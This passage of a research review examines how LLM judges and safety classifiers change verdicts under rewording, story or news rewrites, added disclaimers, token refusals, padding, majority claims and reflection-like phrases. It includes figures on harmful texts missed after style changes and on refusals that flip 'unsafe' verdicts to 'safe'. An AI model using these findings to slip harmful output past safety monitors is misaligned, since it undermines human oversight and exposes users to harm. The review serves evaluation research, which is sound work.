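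These averages count each group equally, however few responses it contains, so they don't mean that a classifier changes its verdict on half of all responses. The clearly unsafe group was probably small, since exact rates of 50%, 60% and 75% are typical of a handful of items. With ordinary rewording, every classifier changed its verdict on fewer than 1% of clearly safe responses.

Some flips may also have been correct, because some rewordings changed the original meaning. The Qwen model both wrote the rewordings and checked them for such changes, but it approved one that turned "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is a different instruction.

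Training made a bigger difference than size. In each family, the small classifier after training flipped less often on ordinary rewordings than the large one did before training. The gains only partly carried over to the unusual styles, where training raised Granite Guardian 8B's flip rate on clearly safe responses from 19% to 27%.

*Know Thy Judge* measured how many harmful texts a classifier misses after a change of style. Its four classifiers come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The largest, HarmBench's 13B model, was the most affected. It missed 12% of harmful texts in their original form, 24% when another model rewrote them as news and 36% when it rewrote them as stories. The story rewrites raised ShieldGemma's miss rate from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 8B missed no more harmful texts than before, but it wrongly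 flagged more safe ones. Bullet points made little difference to any of the four.

These percentages come from only 50 harmful texts, so a 10-point rise means five more misses. The HarmBench classifier is also a version of Llama 2, an older model than the one behind Llama Guard 3, and this difference might explain its result better than its size does.

Llama Guard 3 8B looks steady in *Know Thy Judge* but unsteady in the study by Pinneri and Louizos, probably because the two studies measured steadiness differently. *Know Thy Judge* rewrote each text once per style and counted every text equally. Pinneri and Louizos counted a flip if any one of several rewordings changed the label, and they gave ambiguous cases a third of the weight.

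### Added commentary around an unchanged reply

Rewriting a text risks changing its meaning. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this risk by leaving each reply unchanged and adding a fixed piece of text before or after it. They used 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals. Their eight judges were a simple keyword filter, two guard models, and four general models, one of which they ran with two prompts.

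The researchers separated additions that only changed the tone, such as disclaimers and moralising, from those that made a new claim. Tone alone changed 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and no more than 0.6% for any other language model. The first two figures are several times the rate at which those judges changed their verdicts on reruns. But after correction for the number of tests, no single tone-only addition made either judge significantly more lenient. Some additions made judges stricter. When a disclaimer came before harmful replies, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught ten that it had missed before and missed none that it had caught before.

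Additions that made a claim had larger effects. One put a token refusal before the unchanged harmful reply, much like the apology that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used. It changed 19.9% of GPT-4o mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe" but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model in the same line, had strongly favoured apologies in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study. Anthropic may have reduced the problem in newer releases, but the two studies also set different tasks. Labelling one reply as unsafe may be easier than choosing between two nearly identical ones.

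Changing the grading prompt made GPT-4o mini much less easily swayed, with no change in model size. The original prompt already included an instruction to judge content rather than tone and a warning that a reply could open with a refusal and still be unsafe. A shorter prompt, limited to whether the reply contained specific and usable harmful content, cut changed verdicts from 19.9% to 1.7%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had similarly suggested asking whether a text contains a particular kind of harm rather than which text is safer.

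Of the two guard models, Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, changed 8.3% of its correct verdicts when the token refusal was added. No addition changed more than 1.2% of correct verdicts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is within the variation seen when that model was rerun. The OpenAI model is larger, but it also comes from a different company and reasons before it answers, so the gap can't be attributed to size. The general judges were all small or mid-range models, and no family appeared in two sizes.

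Two annotators checked 100 of the changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. The other 10 came from replies that the source data set had wrongly labelled as refusals.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that judges were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on unsafe financial advice. The judges' consistency also varied with the language and style of the text, and different judges often disagreed about the same output. A judge that passes a style test on violent content could therefore still be easy to sway on subtler harms.

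### Moral dilemmas

On moral questions, however, larger models sometimes respond more to how a situation is described. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They added a vivid description of the suffering involved, replaced a stranger with a relative, or spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the probability of choosing the rule-breaking action.

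| Model size | Vivid suffering | Close relationship | Stated benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10B | 4.6 | 3.1 | 10.8 |
| 10B to 100B | 9.2 | 8.3 | 12.1 |
| Over 100B | 9.2 | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Vivid suffering shifted the larger models' preferences about twice as much as the small models', and a close relationship shifted them about three times as much. The two larger groups seem to contain only a few models each, and the groups mix different families. Within the Llama and Qwen families, larger and newer models tended to reverse their choice less often. The two findings are compatible because a model that starts with a firm preference can shift by ten points without reversing its choice. Only 6.5% of the dilemmas were near an even split for the largest models, compared with 17% for the smallest.

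Responding to these changes isn't clearly a mistake. Sauter and Schirmer treat them as morally relevant, and many people would say that a duty to one's own child differs from a duty to a stranger. In Sauter and Schirmer's survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, vivid suffering moved the answers by 10.5 points and a close relationship by 12.2, so the larger models were closer to the human figures. Of the three changes, the vivid description is the most like a style cue, because the suffering it describes was already part of the story. Greater sensitivity to that change in large models would be the most worrying for a judge.

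A judge can also respond too little to context. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tested 13 general and safety-specific judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the context, or the definition of safety they were given, conflicted with their existing judgment. Such a judge could do well on a robustness test and still be wrong when the context should change the verdict.

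The way a story is told sways large models even when its facts stay the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) had four large models decide who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and then in edited versions of those posts. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the models on the same text did. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's usual phrases, changed 24.3%. That rate was lowest for GPT-4.1 (17.2%) and highest for Qwen 2.5 72B (30.2%).

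Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all kept the original conflict. Verdict changes were concentrated in close cases. Across all the edits, models changed 54% of their verdicts that no one was at fault, but only 9% of those that blamed the other person. Attempts to influence the verdict could also backfire. For example, adding a line in which the narrator denied doing anything wrong made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator. The study did not include smaller models for comparison, so it shows only that size does not remove the problem.

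Agreement with human moral views improves with size, though slowly. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters, on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. It measured how strongly nine factors, such as age and the number of people, affected each model's choices, and compared the pattern with millions of human decisions. The distance D between the two fell with model size S roughly as D ∝ S^−0.10, so it was about 21% smaller for a model ten times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models.

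That measures agreement and doesn't show whether larger models give the same answer when the presentation changes. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested one such change, the language of the question, on 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models tended to score higher on moral reasoning overall, but the gaps between languages did not consistently shrink as models grew.

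## Does the same model become harder to sway when it reasons before scoring?

Reasoning before scoring often makes a model harder to sway, at least when the model is small and the questions have checkable answers. When Qwen3 4B reasoned first, padding and most irrelevant labels changed fewer of its verdicts. Much of that gain probably comes from higher accuracy, which leaves fewer close calls that a cue could change. When there is no right answer to check, as in a choice between two investments, reasoning can make the order of the options matter more.

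### Why reasoning should help

Suppose a judge compares two solutions to an equation, one long, tidy and wrong, the other short and right. If it scores them immediately, it has little to go on except how they look, and polish is a reasonable guide to quality when nothing better is available. Solving the equation first lets it check each solution against its own result, so it has much less need to rely on appearance. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when it solved the maths problems before grading them.

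In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to reason as judges by rewarding correct verdicts. The models learned to list criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck each response against it. None of these steps involves a response's length or tone.

But the argument applies only when the judge has something to check. A cover letter has no correct answer to work out, and the judge's reasoning may end up describing the surface features it was supposed to ignore. In the persuasion study by Hwang and colleagues, a Qwen 2.5 judge sometimes cited the persuasive remark as a reason for a higher score.

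### Turning thinking on and off

The cleanest test is to switch a model's thinking mode on and off. The weights stay the same and the prompt can too, so a difference in verdicts must come from the reasoning or the settings that change with it.

Turning thinking off may not stop a model from reasoning, though. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) gave maths and science questions to Qwen3 models with thinking turned off, and found reasoning in the visible part of 92% to 100% of their outputs. The switch often shortens the reasoning and moves it from a separate block into the visible output. A comparison between the two modes may therefore understate the effect of reasoning.

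### The Qwen3 experiment

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran this test on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models judged pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Its four categories are ordinary chat, hard chat, safety, and reasoning (which here means maths and code). The judges saw every pair in both orders. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

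| Judge | Thinking | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| 0.6B | On | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| 1.7B | Off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| 1.7B | On | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| 4B | Off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| 4B | On | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Thinking raised the 4B judge's average accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much computation. Showing the judge seven worked examples instead raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used eight times as much computation. Thinking also raised the 4B judge's average across 23 other languages from 75.6% to 84.5%. The smallest judge remained below 50% on hard chat and safety with or without thinking, so reasoning didn't make up for its lack of ability.

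The researchers then tested the 4B judge on 1,000 sampled pairs with six changes. They swapped the answers or added one of four sentences:

- a claim that 90% of people preferred one assistant
- a label saying that an assistant was Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert
- a label giving an assistant a demographic identity, such as "refugee"
- an irrelevant remark about an assistant volunteering at an animal shelter

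For the sixth change, another model lengthened the wrong answer with redundant sentences. The researchers did this only for hard chat and for maths and code.

The next table shows what they call consistency, which corresponds to the robustness rate, in percent.

| Change | All categories, thinking off | All categories, thinking on | Hard chat, thinking off | Hard chat, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
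| Answers swapped | 83.4 | 91.3 | 72.8 | 80.0 |
| Majority claim | 86.6 | 91.8 | 79.2 | 84.4 |
| Model or expert label | 91.2 | 93.2 | 85.7 | 83.7 |
| Demographic label | 87.8 | 93.2 | 79.3 | 87.9 |
| Irrelevant remark | 89.2 | 93.8 | 84.1 | 89.1 |
| Wrong answer lengthened | 73.9 | 83.5 | 59.5 | 71.9 |

Averaged over the six changes, the rate was about 91% with thinking and 85% without. The one exception on hard chat was the model or expert label, which changed more verdicts with thinking on. That difference was only two points and could easily be chance, since the hard chat figures rest on a few hundred pairs at most. On ordinary chat, thinking made almost no difference to the effect of any change, but the judge was already steady there.

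The padding result is hard to interpret because Jayarao and colleagues describe these figures as consistency in their text but as accuracy in a caption. Consistency fits most of the table better, since the 79% figure for the majority claim on hard chat is far above the non-thinking judge's 60% accuracy there. If the padding figures are consistency, padding changed 41% of the non-thinking judge's verdicts on hard chat and 28% of the thinking judge's. If they are accuracy, padding lowered the thinking judge's accuracy on hard chat by about seven points (78.8% to 71.9%) and the non-thinking judge's by less than one. The thinking judge would then still be more accurate on padded answers, but padding would have affected it more. This second comparison is rough because the padded pairs were only a subset.

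### How much of the gain is just accuracy?

A judge can become steadier without becoming any better at ignoring cues. Suppose it works out the right verdict on a share *k* of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. Its accuracy is then

k + (1 − k)/2.

If a researcher swaps the answers and the judge tosses its coins again, the same answer wins in *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of the pairs, which equals the judge's accuracy. Its robustness rate therefore rises point for point with its accuracy, even though no cue sways it.

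Qwen3 4B behaved almost exactly like this on maths and code. With thinking off, it judged 77.1% of pairs correctly and gave the same verdict after a swap on 76.4%. With thinking on, the figures rose to 96.1% and 96.4%. Higher accuracy could therefore explain all of the gain from thinking on maths and code, and that category accounts for nearly two thirds of the average gain across the five changes other than padding.

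The animal-shelter remark is a useful comparison because it should have little effect of its own. On hard chat, the majority claim changed more verdicts than the shelter remark did, by 4.9 percentage points with thinking off and 4.7 with thinking on. Thinking made the judge steadier under both sentences, but it hardly reduced the extra effect of hearing that most people preferred one answer. The shelter remark isn't a perfect control, since it praises an assistant. Rerunning the judge on identical prompts would have been better, especially as it sampled its answers with some randomness in both modes, but Jayarao and colleagues don't report such a test.

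Hard chat offers some evidence that thinking reduces the influence of style itself, though this evidence comes from accuracy rather than robustness. Many of these pairs set a fluent answer that misses the request against a plainer one that meets it. With thinking off, the judge gave the same verdict after a swap 72.8% of the time but was right only 60.1% of the time, so it must have been consistently wrong on a good number of pairs. Thinking raised accuracy by 19 points but robustness to a swap by only 7, so it seems to have replaced many consistent mistakes with correct verdicts. We would expect this if the judge had been favoring fluent answers, but thinking may also have led it to misread the instructions less often.

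Thinking didn't help on every pair. On hard chat, the judge was right only with thinking on in 22.5% of cases and only with thinking off in 4.0%.

### Safety verdicts

Thinking helped much less on safety, adding 3.5 points of accuracy at 4B and almost nothing at 0.6B or 1.7B. A written rubric helped the two larger models far more. Accuracy reached 95.3% at 4B, compared with 87.7% for thinking, and 84.5% at 1.7B, compared with 71.7%. At 0.6B, the rubric made the judge worse than with no help.

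Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety verdicts depend on following a policy, which a judge has to guess if it reasons without a rubric. That is plausible, and it fits the finding by Zhou and colleagues that a narrower grading prompt made GPT-4o mini much less easily swayed by a token refusal. But the rubrics also revealed part of the answer, because Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate one for each subset of the benchmark. In the rubric for dangerous requests, they told the judge that a refusal was correct, and in the one for harmless prompts that models often refuse, they told it to reward a direct answer. A developer grading new conversations wouldn't know in advance which rubric to use.

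Other kinds of help also improved safety accuracy more than thinking did at 4B. Accuracy was 90.6% to 91.7% with three to seven labelled examples and 90.0% with a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

With thinking, the safety robustness rate rose by 3.4 points for the majority claim and by less than two points for each of the other added sentences. None of the added sentences was an apology or a disclaimer, so the experiment doesn't show whether thinking would weaken the strong preference for apologetic text that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured.

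### Larger models and other tasks

Four billion parameters is small for a judge, and the benefit may shrink as models grow. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested InternVL3.5, a family of models that can judge answers about images, with and without thinking. Thinking helped the 8B judge on every measure but gave larger judges little benefit, and the researchers warn that it may amplify the larger judges' biases.

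Results on moral verdicts are more encouraging. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared instant and thinking modes in five frontier models. Thinking reduced inconsistency linked to demographic details in three of the models and increased it in none. Agreement between the models barely moved. "Thinking" covered very different amounts of work, however, from an average of 33 tokens per verdict for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. (Whether more reasoning is better is a separate question from whether to reason at all.)

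Reasoning can also lead a model to give more weight to text that merely sounds rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. They varied how one source presented its estimate, from a bare claim to a description of a plausible method with statistics. The models they ran both with and without thinking were Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B. In three of these four, the analytical presentation pulled the model's own estimate further when thinking was on.

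That can be reasonable, because a sound method is a good reason to trust a source, but the models gave nearly as much credit to impossible statistics. One source reported a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400, when the true margin would be well over a point. Every model caught the flaw at least 95% of the time when asked to review the claim by itself. When the claim appeared in the group chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the figure in its reasoning in only 29% of cases, and it still endorsed the source in about half of those. Telling the models to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically made no meaningful difference.

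Grading answers is a different task from weighing sources, but the problem is similar. A judge may be able to spot a bad number in a confident, technical-looking answer, but that ability helps little if the judge doesn't use it.

### When there is nothing to check

The clearest case of reasoning making things worse comes from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026). Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a level of risk, and varied the order to estimate how much it affected the choice. In a follow-up test, they asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing.

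The first two columns of figures below show the factor by which position multiplied the odds of choosing the favoured slot. The last two show how much extra expected return, in percentage points, would have had roughly the same influence, calculated by dividing the position effect by each model's sensitivity to returns.

| Model | Odds, no chain of thought | Odds, chain of thought | Return equivalent, no chain of thought | Return equivalent, chain of thought |
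|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 | 13.8 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.0 | 8.4 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.4 | 3.1 (second slot) | 1.0 | 1.9 (second slot) |

Position bias grew in all four models, and in Qwen3 8B it also switched from the first option to the second. The return equivalents matter because a chain of thought made most of the models' choices more decisive in general, which would strengthen the effect of position along with everything else. Position still gained influence relative to returns in every case, so decisiveness doesn't explain the whole increase.

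Qwen3 8B is the weakest of the four cases because its estimated bias depends heavily on which pairs of portfolios it sees. When Buchanan and Foster drew the pairs at random, the model already favoured the second slot by a factor of about 2.7 without a chain of thought.

This result seems to contradict the Qwen3 judging experiment, in which thinking made verdicts steadier when the answers swapped places. A difference between the tasks could explain this. Choosing between a safer portfolio and a more profitable one depends on taste, so reasoning can't uncover a correct answer. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may rationalize a preference for one position instead of correcting it. In the judging experiment, the gain was greatest on maths and code, where reasoning can find the answer, and thinking didn't make verdicts on ordinary chat any steadier when the answers swapped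 places.

Position also matters less when one option is clearly better. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, position never decided the choice in 1,260 comparisons without a chain of thought. It decided 42% of choices between portfolios that the models valued about equally. If judging works the same way, reasoning should help most when it turns a close call into a clear one, and could do harm when the call stays close. But the study had small models choose portfolios rather than judge answers, and position isn't a style cue. It gives a reason to test reasoning judges on open-ended answers, but doesn't show that they would fail.

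### Judges trained to reason

Some developers train a model to reason specifically as a judge. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, rewarding them based on the format of their reasoning and how closely their scores matched existing labels. The prompt told the judge to avoid bias from order, length and style, but of these three, the researchers tested only order bias.

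The trained 7B judge gave the same verdict when the answers were swapped 84.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the original model. It favoured the first answer in 5.4% of cases, down from 13.0%, but still favoured the second in about 10%, so its remaining errors were more lopsided than before. GPT-4 supplied the training labels, so a judge rewarded for matching them could learn GPT-4's stylistic preferences along with its better judgments.

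Whitehouse and colleagues also focused on answer order when they trained their J1 judges. On one benchmark with checkable answers, swapping the order changed 44.1% of verdicts from the original Llama 3.1 8B. Training the model to reason as a judge, with each pair shown in only one order, cut that to 36.7%. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders cut it further, to 28.7%, a drop about as large as the one from the general training. The same approach might work for padding or tone, but neither team tried it.

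J1's score on RM-Bench is the closest either study comes to a test of style. The benchmark checks whether a judge can spot subtle errors and resist differences in style. Training raised the score from 54.0 to 73.4 at 8B and from 69.5 to 82.7 at 70B. A Llama 8B model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, but not trained as a judge, reached 69.3, so general reasoning ability may account for most of the gain at that size. Whitehouse and colleagues report only the overall score, so the judges could have improved at finding errors, ignoring style, or both.

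## Why are reasoning models more easily swayed by some cues?

Some reasoning models are easier to sway than similar models that don't reason, but mainly when the worse answer is long, detailed or otherwise attractive on the surface. One likely cause is that a judge checking answers against a list of qualities gives credit for length and detail even when the answer doesn't do what was asked. Two studies by overlapping teams also reported that reasoning models are more easily swayed by majority claims and by phrases that imitate reflection, but the evidence in their figures for those conclusions is much weaker.

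### Four matched pairs

*Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning models in four matched pairs. One pairs DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and another pairs Alibaba's QwQ-32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. The other two pairs come from Qwen3, which Alibaba released in separate "Thinking" and "Instruct" versions.

The reasoning models were generally better judges. All four were more accurate on RewardBench, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, and three of the four were more accurate on JudgeBench, another set of pairs with a known better answer. On JudgeBench, QwQ-32B scored 79.8%, against 60.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The exception was R1, which scored 80.5% against 84.2% for V3. Huang and colleagues attribute this to R1's tendency to make up facts. Reasoning models were also mostly better at resisting instructions hidden in the text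 they judged.

Two further tests used wrong answers that look good. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, built the first of these, which Huang and colleagues call BiasBench. Park and colleagues ran several judges on existing benchmarks, looked for patterns in their mistakes, and wrote or edited examples of each pattern until they all agreed on which answer was right. In each example, the wrong answer has one of six attractions:

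- it is much longer
- it contains concrete details, such as citations, numbers or technical terms
- it continues a text that the user supplied instead of doing what the user asked with it
- it answers a question inside the supplied text instead of the user's own request
- it invents content when the user forgot to supply any
- it repeats familiar knowledge that doesn't quite fit the request

The second test, LLMBar, includes pairs of answers where the worse one departs from the instruction but often reads well. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on each test.

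| Non-reasoning and reasoning judge | BiasBench, non-reasoning | BiasBench, reasoning | LLMBar, non-reasoning | LLMBar, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 81.25 | 65.0 | 76.5 | 79.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B | 82.5 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, Instruct and Thinking | 81.25 | 77.5 | 59.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, Instruct and Thinking | 80.0 | 75.0 | 64.6 | 77.6 |

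BiasBench has only 80 items. R1 got 13 fewer right than V3, and QwQ-32B got 12 fewer than Qwen 2.5 32B. If the judges' errors were independent, gaps that large would arise by chance only about 2% or 3% of the time. The Qwen3 gaps of three and four items are in the same direction but could easily be due to chance.

LLMBar's adversarial part is larger, at 319 pairs, and most of the gains there are solid. QwQ-32B got about 37 more pairs right than its counterpart, and the 30B Qwen3 Thinking model got about 76 more. R1 got only eight more right than V3, doing better on two of the four subsets and worse on the other two, including the largest.

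BiasBench has no version of each item without the attractive feature, so it doesn't measure susceptibility directly, and a low score could come from ordinary mistakes. But the way Park and colleagues chose the items doesn't explain the result. They looked for examples that misled judges such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, none of which were reasoning models, so the selection should have made the test harder for non-reasoning judges.

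### Why checking an answer point by point could backfire

Huang and colleagues suggest that reasoning judges are swayed because they often score an answer on one quality after another. A long answer looks complete and a detailed one looks well informed, so the judge gives credit for both. The same process catches answers that plainly fail to follow the instruction, as in LLMBar.

Their results by category partly support this. Compared with V3, R1 lost five items on length, three on concrete detail and five on continued text, and none in the other three categories. QwQ-32B lost three in each of those first three categories and three in the other three combined. Length and detail account for 14 of the 25 items the two models lost.

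Another eight come from continued text, and these fit the explanation less well. An answer that continues a story instead of summarising it has failed to follow the instruction, and reasoning judges are supposed to catch that kind of failure. Perhaps a continuation scores well on coherence and relevance when the judge considers those qualities separately, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

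Another of their experiments makes the explanation more plausible. They took pairs in which one answer was better overall but the other was better in a single respect, such as helpfulness. They asked the judge for an overall verdict, then told it to consider only that respect. When the judge had first chosen the better overall answer, R1 switched as instructed 95.2% of the time, compared with 87.8% for V3. The reasoning model switched more often in all four pairs of models.

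Reasoning judges seem to apply a stated criterion more strictly. If the prompt names no criteria, a judge has to choose its own, and it could easily give thoroughness or specificity at least as much weight as doing what the user asked. This would also explain why R1 and QwQ-32B did much better on BiasBench when the judge first wrote a plan that separated primary criteria from secondary ones.

### Majority claims

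In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested cues that come from outside the answer. They paired R1, a reasoning judge, with V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. They also paired the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B with a reasoning version that DeepSeek had distilled, or trained on R1's outputs. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning judge, served as an outside comparison.

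The judges saw 100 pairs from each of four preference data sets: Emerton (varied tasks), Orca (academic questions), Py-DPO (Python code), and Truthy (factual accuracy). The researchers added a sentence saying that 90% of people believed the wrong answer was better. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge lost.

| Judge | Reasoning model | Emerton | Orca | Python | Truthy |
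|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 45 | 36 | 30 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 36 | 17 | 16 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 56 | 32 | 30 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, distilled from R1 | Yes | 44 | 35 | 12 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | No | 11 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

In Wang and colleagues' matched pairs, the reasoning models were less vulnerable to majority claims than the ordinary ones, although the paper concludes that reasoning models "tend to be more vulnerable." R1 lost less accuracy than V3 on all four data sets, and the distilled Llama lost less than the ordinary one on three. R1's robustness rate was also higher than V3's on all four, for example 77% against 62% on Orca.

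The conclusion may reflect how badly R1 did in absolute terms. The sentence about the 90% cut its accuracy on Emerton from 73% to 37%, so a fairly good judge became one that was usually wrong. Reasoning didn't protect R1, but V3 fell further, from 70% to 25%, and GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, was the steadiest judge by a wide margin. Whatever made GPT-4o resistant to majority claims mattered more than whether a judge reasoned.

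These figures are noisy. Before the researchers added any cue, V3 got 70% of Emerton pairs right in this experiment and 54% in the next one. A difference of a few points on one data set means little, but R1's advantage over V3 appears on all four data sets and ranges from 6 to 19 points.

### False authority and answer order

On the preference data sets, the authority cue was an invented citation after the wrong answer. It rarely misled the judges, and sometimes they became more accurate. On Emerton, R1's accuracy rose from 68% to 81%, and GPT-4o's from 66% to 80%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the citation may have prompted the judges to check the answers more carefully. A simpler explanation is that the judges marked down answers with an odd citation. If so, adding a citation to the better answer should lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues added citations only to wrong answers, so their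 results are consistent with both explanations.

A stronger cue did mislead the judges. On multiple-choice questions in maths, chemistry, history and psychology, the researchers added a claim that a renowned professor had endorsed a particular wrong option. R1 lost 11 points of accuracy on average, while V3 lost 22. But the distilled Llama lost 20 points and the ordinary version lost 14. Reasoning seems to have helped in the first matched pair and hurt in the second. GPT-4o lost only about 7 points.

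Wang and colleagues also reported that reasoning models consistently favour the last option. On Emerton, R1 was right 85% of the time when the correct answer came second and 60% when it came first. But the figures for V3, which is not a reasoning model, were 93% and 39%. Averaged over the four preference data sets, the gap between the two positions was 11 points for R1 and about 35 for V3. The researchers acknowledge that V3 shows a similar pattern and suggest that DeepSeek's training data may be responsible. That seems a better explanation than reasoning, since V3 had the stronger preference.

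### Phrases that imitate reflection

R1's leaning towards the second answer led to another idea, that reasoning models may treat whatever comes last as the conclusion of a train of thought. If so, putting a phrase such as "let me think" between two answers should make the second more attractive. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, using a benchmark called THEATER and 17 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, ten of them reasoning models.

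The benchmark uses the same eight data sets, with the multiple-choice questions reduced to one right and one wrong option. In the simple-cue test, the researchers put one of three phrases between the answers: a repeated "wait", "let me think", or a remark about having second thoughts. They reported that non-reasoning models averaged robustness rates about 10% higher. An earlier version of the study, *Reasoning Models Can be Easily Hacked by Fake Reasoning Bias*, made the stronger claim that reasoning models were more prone to the problem, especially on subjective tasks.

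The results by data set show a smaller difference. The table gives robustness rates in percent and the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Data set | Robustness, non-reasoning | Robustness, reasoning | Accuracy lost, non-reasoning | Accuracy lost, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton | 82 | 78 | 8 | 9 |
| Orca | 86 | 81 | 11 | 9 |
| Python | 88 | 85 | 3 | 3 |
| Truthy | 65 | 55 | 14 | 10 |
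| Maths | 90 | 87 | 3 | 3 |
| Chemistry | 73 | 68 | 9 | 5 |
| History | 92 | 88 | 3 | 3 |
| Psychology | 95 | 92 | 2 | 2 |

The gap in robustness is 10 points on Truthy but only 3 to 5 points elsewhere. Reasoning models didn't lose more accuracy than the others, except for a single point on Emerton. If they changed more verdicts but lost no more accuracy, many of the extra changes must have gone from wrong to right. We would expect this from random variation between runs, which the researchers didn't subtract even though they sampled every model at a temperature of 0.7.

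The two groups also contain very different models. The reasoning group includes distilled models with as few as 7 billion parameters, and it was less accurate than the non-reasoning group on every data set even before the researchers added a phrase. In a preliminary test on the history questions, the 7B distilled model was right only 53% of the time and kept 62% of its verdicts after the researchers inserted "let me think". A judge so close to guessing would change many of its verdicts whatever the researchers inserted. The full R1 and V3 models became slightly more accurate with the phrase. R1 gained 4 points and kept 91% of its verdicts, while V3 gained 3 points and kept 95%.

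Some of the preliminary figures can't be right as printed. OpenAI's o1 supposedly kept 96% of its verdicts while its accuracy fell from 89% to 83%, but if only 4% of verdicts changed, accuracy could fall by at most 4 points.

### The wrong answer always came second

In the simple-cue test, the second answer was always wrong. If "let me think" made a judge lean towards whichever answer followed it, accuracy would fall in this test. The same leaning would have raised accuracy if the right answer had come second.

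The test therefore can't show how much the phrases harm a judge that sees answers in random order. It also can't show that the judge mistook the phrases for real reasoning, because the researchers didn't try a neutral interruption of the same length. Any break between the answers might have strengthened an existing preference for the second one.

DeepSeek-V3's results show how much the layout matters. When a phrase was inserted, the model was right on only about 34% of Truthy pairs, far below the 50% expected by chance. This is hardly surprising given its strong preference for second answers in the earlier study, and it is weak evidence about V3's ability to recognise the better answer.

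### Arguments for the wrong answer

A second THEATER test doesn't have this flaw, because the researchers randomised the order. After both answers, they added one of three texts supporting the wrong answer. The first was a bare assertion, such as a claim that most experts agreed with that answer. The second was a short argument with several steps. The third imitated a change of mind, starting with the right answer and then rejecting it.

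The bare assertion generally swayed judges the most. On the preference data sets, reasoning models kept about 40% of their verdicts after it, compared with 60% after the imitated change of mind. The THEATER researchers suggest that the doubts expressed in the longer text may have weakened its effect. A bare appeal to experts resembles the majority and authority claims in the earlier study, so this part of the benchmark may measure deference more than susceptibility to false reasoning.

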